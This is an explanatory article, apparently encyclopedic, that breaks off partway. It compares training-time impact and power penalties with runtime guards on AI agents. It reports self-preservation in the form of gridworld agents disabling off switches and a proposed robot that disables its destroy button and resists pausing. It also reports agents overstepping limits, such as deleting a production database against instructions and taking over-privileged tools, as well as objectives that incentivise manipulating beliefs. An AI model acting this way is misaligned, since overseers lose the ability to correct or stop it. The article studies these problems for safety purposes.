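# Limiting AI influence through training penalties or runtime guards

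## What it means to limit an AI system's influence, and where the limit can sit

Limiting an AI system's influence means restricting how much its actions change the world, or how much they could. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The practical need has grown as companies connect language models to email, payment cards and file systems. Engineers can build a limit into the training objective, so that the system learns to avoid large effects, or into controls around the system that restrict what it can do while it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar division between techniques for more reliable AI that target the model and those that target the broader system around it.

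### An agent and how it learns

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a game-playing program, a robot controller or a language model with tools. For example, a company might use a language model as an office assistant that can send messages from the company's email, spend money with a payment card and edit files on a shared drive. A manager might ask it to pay the printer's invoice and file the receipt.

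At each step the assistant uses the information it has (the request, the inbox, the result of its last action) to pick an action, such as opening a file or making a payment. The policy is the rule it uses to make that choice. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Baracaldo (2026) points out in *From Alignment to Access Control* that security engineers use "policy" to mean formal access rules. Here it always means the agent's own rule for acting.

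Training also needs a reward, a number that scores how things went. The assistant attempts a task, perhaps in a simulated office. A program, a human rater or another model scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the actions behind high scores become more likely, and the cycle starts again, often many thousands of times. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, give the standard statement of the aim, which is to find the policy π that maximises

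J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen.

Unless the company continues to train it, a deployed assistant has only its weights and whatever the company has put around them. The reward is no longer applied, so a limit that was part of it can act only through the habits it left in the weights.

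### Impact, power and influence

Impact is how much an agent's actions change the world from what it would otherwise have been. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. An impact penalty is meant to avoid the need for such a list by reducing the reward in proportion to some general measure of change. This measure needs a baseline, the state or action (often doing nothing) that the change is measured against.

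The robot that breaks the vase has had an impact but has gained no power. Power is an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals from its current state. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give money as an example of something that increases power and physical restraint as something that reduces it. Formally, they measure power by drawing many reward functions at random and averaging how well the best possible policy for each could do from the agent's current state. Suppose each state is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state scores 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states scores 2/3, because the better of two random draws is higher on average than a single draw.

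Suppose the office assistant, while looking for the invoice, copies every password it finds on the shared drive into its notes and never uses one. No files have changed and no money has moved, so the impact is close to zero. But the assistant can now do many things it could not do before. Amodei and colleagues had a similar worry about a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there.

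Unused permissions are common in computing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Companies designed these existing deployments for people and conventional software. Language model agents seem to add another problem by choosing tools with more privilege than the job needs. In a test across 544 scenarios cited in the same paper, 6 of 11 agents did this in over 30% of cases.

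Amodei and colleagues show how using one number to measure both impact and power can go badly wrong. Empowerment, one measure of control, captures how precisely an agent's actions determine what happens next. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it. Penalising empowerment could also backfire, since an agent might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly treats impact and power as separate problems. Turner offers a method for reducing an agent's impact but states plainly that the thesis has no reliable way to prevent agents from seeking power.

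An agent's influence is the effect it has, or could have, on the world and on people. Some influence is the reason for having the agent. If a manager asks an AI assistant which of three printers to use, and an honest comparison of prices changes the manager's mind, the assistant has influenced the decision by doing its job. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason.

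The difference can be hard to see from the actions alone. The assistant might leave the cheapest printer off its shortlist, or put its favourite first with a warmer description. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) call this selection power in *Towards Selection as Power*, and argue that safeguards on the final action miss it because every option on the list may be permissible. In the office case, the only action is an email to the manager, which the assistant is allowed to send. Limiting the assistant's tools would therefore leave this channel open, and limiting all of its influence would make it useless.

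### The test that separates trained limits from runtime guards

Developers write a trained limit into the training objective as a penalty or a constraint, and after training the limit exists only in the policy. Impact penalties are one form. Another is constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping a separate expected cost at or below a set threshold, such as an average of one misdirected email per thousand tasks.

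A runtime guard is a control outside the policy that restricts or checks the policy's actions while it runs. An action filter, also called a shield or safety filter, checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent may take, or how much of a resource it may use, in a given time, such as ten payments a day.

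One question sorts most cases. If someone deleted the limit from everything except the policy's weights, would it still act? Imagine copying the assistant's weights to a bare computer with a new mailbox and a new payment card, and leaving behind the company's instructions, filters and spending caps. Then ask it to wire £50,000 to a stranger. If it still declines, the limit is a trained one. If the money goes, whatever used to stop the payment was a runtime guard. (By the same question, a penalty that software computes at run time and uses to veto actions is a guard, whatever its name.)

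When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over each downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls lost, including monitoring, rate limits and the ability to revoke access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that users can also trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters.

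A limit can pass the test without being strong. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the opposite operation, retraining the weights while leaving the surrounding systems unchanged. This leaves behaviour stored in the weights directly vulnerable, but account-level rate limits, separate moderation classifiers and external sandboxes can keep working if the person retraining the model does not also control the platform. Because the two kinds of limit can be removed in different ways, a developer assessing an agent's safety has to ask who can access the weights and who can access the systems around them.

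### Four hard cases

A refusal learned in training is a trained limit, even though it appears only at run time. To a manager, an assistant trained to reply "I can't make that payment" looks much like an assistant with a filter in front of it. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes training-time alignment as replacing one set of model parameters with another, after which the model produces every answer from the new set. The refusal is therefore part of the model's weights and is copied along with them, and there is no separate component to remove.

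A limit can be an instruction in the prompt. Companies usually steer a language model with system-level instructions, such as "Never spend more than £500 without approval." *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes these as constraints and preferences that have higher priority than a user's immediate request and are meant to persist across interactions. The rule disappears if the prompt is deleted, so it is not a trained limit. It is also an unusual guard, because nothing outside the model checks the payment. The rule's text is outside the model's weights, but the limit depends on a tendency to obey that is in the weights.

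*IH-Benchmark* (2026) shows that dependence. It measured how often models follow a system instruction when a user's request conflicts with it. Average compliance was 78.3% with a simply worded rule, 93.2% when the rule explicitly rejected attempts to override it, and 85.0% with a still stronger wording. Models differed widely. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1% between the second and third wordings, while GPT 5.4 already complied 98.4% of the time with the first.

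Baracaldo calls the practice "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The database itself should have enforced access rules. Prompt instructions seem to belong with the runtime guards, since they fail the deletion test, but they also have the weaknesses of training. Developers can put the same rule in a prompt or train it into the model. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes prompting agents to prefer the least privileged tool that would do the job, and separately training that preference with example-based fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only the trained preference would remain if the prompt were removed.

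**A learned classifier that checks outputs** is a runtime guard, even though it is trained, because its weights are separate from the policy's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separately trained classifiers that examine a language model's inputs and outputs. In the version that worked best, the classifier does next-token prediction, the same kind of task that language models train on. If the classifier were removed, the policy would behave exactly as it did before the classifier was added. Like a trained limit, the classifier can fail, since a network that learned from examples can misjudge inputs unlike them. Arguments about guards often confuse whether a control is learned with whether it sits outside the policy.

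Some developers switch on the filter, or shield, while the agent is still learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so in a small grid world with lava, where the learning agent commits only a few violations. The evidence is discouraging, however, on whether the agent absorbs the filter's caution, which would turn the guard into a trained limit. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested trained agents with the shield off in a game where two snakes compete for apples. The agent trained without a shield did better than every agent trained with one, including those penalized 100 points for each action the shield blocked.

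The researchers suggest that the agent never connects the penalty with the collision because the penalty applies to a move that might lead to a collision some steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also warns about agents over-relying on a shield when developers switch it off suddenly, and proposes phasing it out by applying it with decreasing probability. The filter remains a runtime guard, separate from any caution the agent learned while using it. To find out how much caution the agent learned, developers have to remove the filter and observe how the agent behaves.

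### Distribution shift and capability gain

A limit that works on the day of release can stop working later because the agent or its circumstances change. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) explains that two settings of a network's weights can both perform well on the training data and still behave differently on data from another distribution. Suppose that in training every large payment request came from the purchasing department. One assistant learns to ask for approval when the sum is large, and another learns to ask when the message comes from purchasing. Their training records are identical, but when marketing sends its first large request, the first assistant asks for approval and the second does not.

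*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) focuses mainly on cases where situations that would distinguish two such goals make up almost none of the training distribution but almost all of the distribution in use.

Capability gain is an increase in what an agent can work out or do, from further training or a new generation of model. It can be isolated by testing whether the agent now succeeds in more of the same situations. Ansari notes that capability can also rise after training, without any change to the weights, when a company lets the model reason for longer or gives it better tools and memory. These gains can affect a limit in much the same way as gains from training.

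Distribution shift and capability gain can each happen without the other. Suppose the company buys a factory and has the same assistant, with the same weights, order industrial chemicals. The distribution has shifted, but the assistant is no more capable. Amodei and colleagues give a similar example of a robot whose office cleaning habits might be dangerous on a factory floor. Capability gain happens alone if the company switches to a newer model while the staff, office and requests stay the same. The old assistant reported failure when it could not open the payroll folder, whereas the new one works out that a spreadsheet macro can read the folder for it. In practice the two changes often happen together, because a more capable agent gets into situations that its predecessor never reached.

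### Where the research effort goes

Academic work focuses much more on training than on runtime guards. Ng, Han and colleagues (*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, 2026) reviewed the titles of 28,560 papers accepted from 2023 to 2025 by three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). Of the papers they tagged as alignment research, about 58–64% concerned interventions during training and about 5–8% concerned mechanisms around a deployed system. They put the ratio between 8:1 and 12:1.

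These are keyword estimates from titles, partly from incomplete web pages, and the researchers are arguing for more work on the runtime side. But the lean towards training appeared at every conference in every year, so the direction is probably right even if the ratio is rough. The training count also includes general methods for shaping a model's behaviour, and limits on impact or power can only be a part of these. The count also misses much of the work on guards. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that systems such as NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs, appear mostly in documentation and technical reports.

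## Impact penalties

With an impact penalty, the reward at each step of training becomes

r(s, a) − λ · d(s⁺ ; b)

where s is the current state (a full description of the situation), a is the action, and r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task. The state after the action is s⁺, the baseline state is b, and d measures how far apart they are. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a robot can take a short route that earns a reward of 10 and breaks a vase, with a penalty of 0.25, or a long route that earns 9, with a penalty of 0.02. Each route's score is its reward minus the penalty times a weight. At a weight of 4, the short route scores higher, 9.00 to 8.92. At a weight of 5, the long route scores higher, 8.90 to 8.75. The routes tie at a weight of about 4.35, where the weighted extra penalty of 0.23 cancels the extra reward of 1. Standing still earns 0 and incurs no penalty,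 but it becomes the best choice only above a weight of 450. This designer therefore has plenty of room for error, because any weight between about 4.35 and 450 makes the long route best.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty to a ban. A ban on irreversible changes would stop a cooking robot from ever breaking an egg, even if its owner wanted an omelette. Under a penalty, the reward for making the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the reward for saving a few seconds cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. They also trace the bad incentives of earlier penalties to two separate choices, the baseline and the measure of deviation from it.

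### The baseline

The simplest baseline for an impact penalty is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes anything. In an office, though, colleagues archive files and pay bills, and each change moves the world further from this baseline. An assistant penalized for that distance would have a reason to prevent these changes, even though it did not cause them. Researchers call this behavior interference.

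Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the dish. The researchers scaled the results so that the best possible behaviour scored 1 and the unwanted behaviour scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents that combined a starting-state baseline with either of the two more refined measures described below took the sushi off the belt and scored 0.

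The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline produces offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good effects of its own task. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Many of the penalized agents lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty rarely did this and scored 0.98, which suggests that the penalty caused the offsetting.

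*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized only once for lifting the vase, when it collects the reward, and putting the vase back does not reduce the penalty. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline did well in both the sushi and vase environments.

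Looking only one step ahead misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline already includes a vase on the belt. The remedy is to simulate what happens if the agent acts and if it does nothing, keeping it idle afterwards in both cases, and compare the results. This requires a model that can predict the consequences, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one.

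Doing nothing may also be a poor baseline for safety. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that on a winding road this baseline always ends in a crash, so an agent driving the car receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it. A better baseline would be something like "keep following the road", but someone has to work out such a baseline separately for each task.

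The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for some offsetting that people would want. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the forward simulation assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Closing the door does not reduce that penalty. The inaction baseline would reward closing the door, but also putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved. They suggest using a causal model to stop the agent from undoing the consequences of finishing its task while letting it undo its other effects, but they had no working method for tasks in general.

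### The measure of deviation

One natural measure of impact is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this measure gives every irreversible change the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks the agent's way. The short route jams the box into a corner permanently. A longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it but cannot return both itself and the box to their exact starting positions. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short one and scored 0 with every baseline.

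Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s ; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(b ; x) − R(s ; x), 0 )

Here S is the set of all possible states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s ; x), the reachability of x from s, is the highest average value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps to x and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The "max" means that the penalty counts only losses of reachability. For example, if there are four states, γ is 1, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline but can now reach only three, the penalty is 1/4. Jamming the box in the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it sideways does, and agents penalized with this measure took the longer route.

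Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces reaching states with pursuing goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had, and penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i by taking action a now and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The denominator adds up what the agent could earn on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

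The penalties in the vase example could come from three auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, the robot could earn 10, 6 and 4 on them, a total of 20. After taking the short route, it could earn 10, 2 and 3. These differ from the values for doing nothing by 0, 4 and 1, which add up to 5, and dividing by 20 gives a penalty of 0.25. After the long route, it could earn 9.8, 6.1 and 4.1, so the differences add up to 0.4 and the penalty is 0.02.

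The auxiliary goals can be random because, according to Turner and colleagues, damage tends to affect many goals at once. Broken factory equipment gets in the way of making almost any product, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often also protect its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. In one of their gridworlds, five random goals were enough.

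AUP also penalizes gains in ability, which relative reachability ignores. The purpose is to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent would be shut down when it does nothing, disabling the switch leaves it able to achieve far more than it could in the baseline, so a penalty on any change discourages this, while a penalty on losses alone does not. AUP would presumably also penalize the office assistant that copies every password on the shared drive, since it could now do better on many goals. Penalizing gains brings AUP closer to a limit on power, although an agent might avoid the penalty by building a helper to act for it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also block desirable changes.

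Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent earned 1 for finishing its task. If it caused a particular side effect, the researchers deducted 2 from its performance score without telling it. The side effects were jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Most versions used 30 random auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67.

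| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP learned by trial and error | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
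| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests in the table because it was run with the inaction baseline and counted only losses. AUP was run with different choices, so the table does not compare the two methods on equal terms. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the choices they made for AUP.

The difference between the first two rows matters more for a trained limit. The agent that passed every test was a planner with a perfect model of its world, and it calculated the penalty nine steps ahead for each action. The agent that learned by trial and error, which is closer to how developers train large systems, disabled the off switch. It calculated the penalty only one step ahead, when an idle agent could still reach the switch in time, so disabling it added little penalty. In an example from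 Turner and colleagues where the only auxiliary goal is staying on, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor (γ) of 0.996 used in the experiments.

None of these measures distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from using a free way to capture carbon dioxide. The designer could choose auxiliary goals that reflect which changes matter, but that would require much of the work of specifying values that the penalty was supposed to avoid.

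### The weight, and agents that stop moving

An agent breaks things if the penalty weight is too low and does nothing if it is too high, because doing nothing incurs no penalty. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, no agent with a weight above 1 reached the goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable and pushed the scaled penalty to 1. The agent would have earned 1 minus the weight, which is negative.

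They suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the designer might jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. They cite an earlier warning by Armstrong and Levinstein that the range of useful weights can be very small. Suppose the measure in the vase example is less discriminating and gives the long route a penalty of 0.22, with the other numbers unchanged. The robot now takes the long route only at weights between about 33 and 41. A designer who tries 50 and then 30 gets a robot that stands still and then one that breaks the vase. If the long route's penalty is 0.24, no weight works, because as the weight rises the robot stops moving before it starts to prefer the long route.

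Lindner and colleagues expect impact penalties to have trouble in chaotic environments, where even a small movement eventually changes something like the weather. Every action looks very different from doing nothing, so the penalty cannot distinguish harmful changes from incidental ones. They add that the problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed effects of their actions. An agent with a poor model of the world cannot predict that crossing the room will change next month's rainfall. One possible fix is to compare how likely various outcomes are with and without the action, averaging over everything else that might disturb the world. Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had built such a penalty.

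Krakovna and colleagues avoided this difficulty by trying eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and keeping the one that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent. That was a reasonable way to find out which designs can work at all, but a company with a new agent would not have a score that already accounts for every side effect it cares about.

### The SafeLife experiments

The early gridworlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid adding and removing cells, earns points for building patterns in marked places or clearing away red cells, and then heads for an exit. Green patterns are fragile and earn it no points. The side-effect score compares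 where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent, using 1,000 states from each case to allow for randomness.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell outside the agent's task that differed from its starting value. They tested each agent on 100 fixed levels of each type. In still levels, the penalty reduced both side effects and performance. On the building task, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 cut normalized side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 and performance from 0.48 to 0.42. At a weight of 2, side effects fell to 0.13 and performance to 0.27.

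The penalty did much worse in levels with spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. As in the far smaller world of the sushi problem, the agent had a reason to restore the starting state, here by wiping out whatever the spawners produced or by destroying the spawners themselves. On the clearing task, a weight of 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. At 1.5, the agent achieved almost nothing (0.01). In a separate navigation task, where the agent only had to reach the exit, even a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7%, with no improvement in safety.

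*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. Relative reachability was impractical because it compares every pair of states, and SafeLife has billions of states. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, which was not designed to relate to green cells. A second network learned over a million steps how well the agent could pursue this goal from different situations. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

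The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | higher | 28% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Clear red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% of the unpenalized agent's | 39% |

AUP's most impressive result is in the last row, where it did better than the unpenalized agent on both reward and side effects. The simple starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on that task. Turner and colleagues suspected that the AUP penalty was accidentally helping the agent learn. On the three tasks without spawners, the simple penalty matched or beat AUP on side effects but earned less reward. In levels that never change by themselves, the simple penalty and the side-effect score both roughly measure how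 much the cells differ from their starting state.

These numbers call for caution, partly because the main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, with only eight levels in each set. In a separate series of runs on the first task, AUP's standard settings kept 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward but left just over half of its side effects, so the 28% figure probably depends a good deal on which levels were used. The same series included agents that were given a new level in every episode. Side effects generally increased with the number of levels, but even AUP's worst settings beat the unpenalized agent.

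The researchers could not fully explain why AUP worked. More auxiliary goals had helped in the earlier gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one. A cruder auxiliary goal, a randomly weighted sum of the values in the picture, halved the side effects near spawners and did little elsewhere. At a final penalty weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. AUP also offered no protection while the agent was still learning.

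### What has followed since 2020

Researchers have continued to use parts of this design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) presents a method for training considerate agents that uses the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative changes, the choice that failed the off-switch test in 2019. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted harm rate, measured against a reference action. This formula has the same structure, but someone has already decided what counts as harm. The paper's examples include patients with early-stage disease, for whom surgery may do more harm than a milder treatment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents AUP with its 2019 formula and adds that penalizing gains as well as losses helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular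 abilities.

The problem is more pressing now that language models use tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs, including 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but clear requests in situations with built-in traps still averaged 8.4%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a task but causes harm, and warns that a finished task may reassure users who would otherwise have checked for damage.

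A general impact penalty would be difficult to apply to such agents, because the training system would need information on what each tool call changes and what would have happened without it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a census of 98,291 registered tools. Descriptions of the tools' effects were common but too coarse for an agent to determine what a particular call would do.

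In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) took a more practical approach and penalized specific bad actions that a program can recognize, such as destructively deleting files or phoning a customer before completing a required check. The agent still earns its reward for the outcome, but it also loses points on the exact action that broke a rule and gains points for meeting a requirement. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small language model trained this way averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for one trained on outcomes alone. The model trained with penalties also took about three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't simply become passive. Both models completed only about one task in ten, so this is a better test of avoiding harm than of combining safety with competence.

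Li and Shi also found paralysis when they removed the outcome reward and left only a penalty, with task success falling to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap, and advise against penalizing lack of progress alone, since an agent can avoid that penalty by doing nothing. Their method seems much easier to use on today's agents than AUP, but it depends on a list of bad actions, so it doesn't prevent harms the designer forgot to list, such as those involving electrical sockets or walls.

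### The penalty on distance from a reference policy

Developers often train language models with a penalty that looks similar on paper. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward becomes

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives it, and β is a weight. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new model is five times as likely as the old one to give an answer, that answer costs about 1.6 times β. The purpose is to stop the model from drifting into strange outputs that happen to score well.

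The KL penalty measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, whereas an impact penalty measures how much the world has changed. Suppose the earlier copy of the office assistant would delete an old shared folder 30% of the time, and the new copy would too. The KL penalty for deleting the folder is then zero, whatever was in it. Yet the penalty applies to a new, friendlier way of starting emails, which harms nobody. The KL penalty can preserve the earlier model's caution, but it cannot make the new model more cautious.

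### Rewarding human power instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving the agent a reward for human power in place of a penalty for its own effects. The agent doesn't try to guess what a person wants. It considers many goals the person might have and estimates the chance V(g) that they could achieve each goal g, given their limited abilities and what everyone else is likely to do. The person's power, in bits, is

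W = log₂ X, where X = Σ_g V(g)²

Someone who can choose between two goals and be sure of achieving either has an X of 2, or one bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance at each has an X of only 1, or zero bits, because squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more.

The agent's reward at each moment then combines everyone's power:

U = −( 1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … )^η

where X₁, X₂ and so on belong to different people, and η is slightly above 1 (1.1 in the experiment) to discourage trading power now for power later. If two people have two sure options each, the sum in the brackets is 1. If the agent takes away one person's last choice, that person's term alone rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however many options the other person gains. The agent therefore cannot justify the loss by making someone else more powerful.

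An impact penalty should count everyone affected, because helping one person can disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated gridworlds in which an assistant helped one user while a bystander was present. The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of these gridworlds, depending largely on the assistant's objective and abilities.

The experimental evidence for the proposal is limited. Heitzig and Potham built one gridworld, in which a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. The robot received no reward for any particular goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way. The human-power objective lowers the robot's score if it fails to help, whereas an impact penalty would give it no reason to do any of this, since doing nothing is never penalized.

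The proposal also has drawbacks as a limit on AI influence, because it puts no direct ceiling on the agent's own power. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and shares its findings with a person. If only the robot can understand some of them, it may gain more power than the person does. They list the following among the incentives that may be "less desirable":

- manipulating what people believe, for example about how others will behave, when accurate beliefs would leave them less able to achieve their goals
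- sometimes refusing to let people destroy it, or even pause it
- widening the gap in power between individual humans and AI systems
- shifting power from some people to others, or from one time to another

Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these are faults, because the agent would do them only when they increased total human power by its own measure. That defence holds only if the measure is right and the agent's model of people is accurate. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

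The refusal to be switched off is the most worrying item for anyone who wants to limit an agent. In a 2026 successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most settings of their model, the robot disables the destroy button because a person who destroyed it would permanently lose its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or believes they depend on it too much. Such a robot has a stronger reason to keep itself running the more useful it is, or believes it is.

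## Constrained reinforcement learning

With an impact penalty, the designer must choose the penalty's weight, and a poor choice can produce an agent that breaks things or one that does nothing. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on harm, and the training algorithm works out how heavily to penalize harm to stay within it.

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent's environment by its states, its actions, the chance of each next state and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost, a second number that the agent runs up as it acts. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

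maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ D

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and D is the budget. Later rewards and costs count for less, as before. The cost can be anything a program can count, such as misdirected emails or seconds spent in a restricted area, and a designer can set several costs with a budget for each.

### Two policies and a budget of 1

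Suppose an agent can follow policy A, which earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4 per episode (one complete attempt at the task), or policy B, which earns 6 at no cost. The budget is an average cost of 1 per episode, so the agent can't always follow A. If it picks A with probability p, its expected cost is 4p, so it can use A at most a quarter of the time. It then earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 on average, the most it can earn within the budget.

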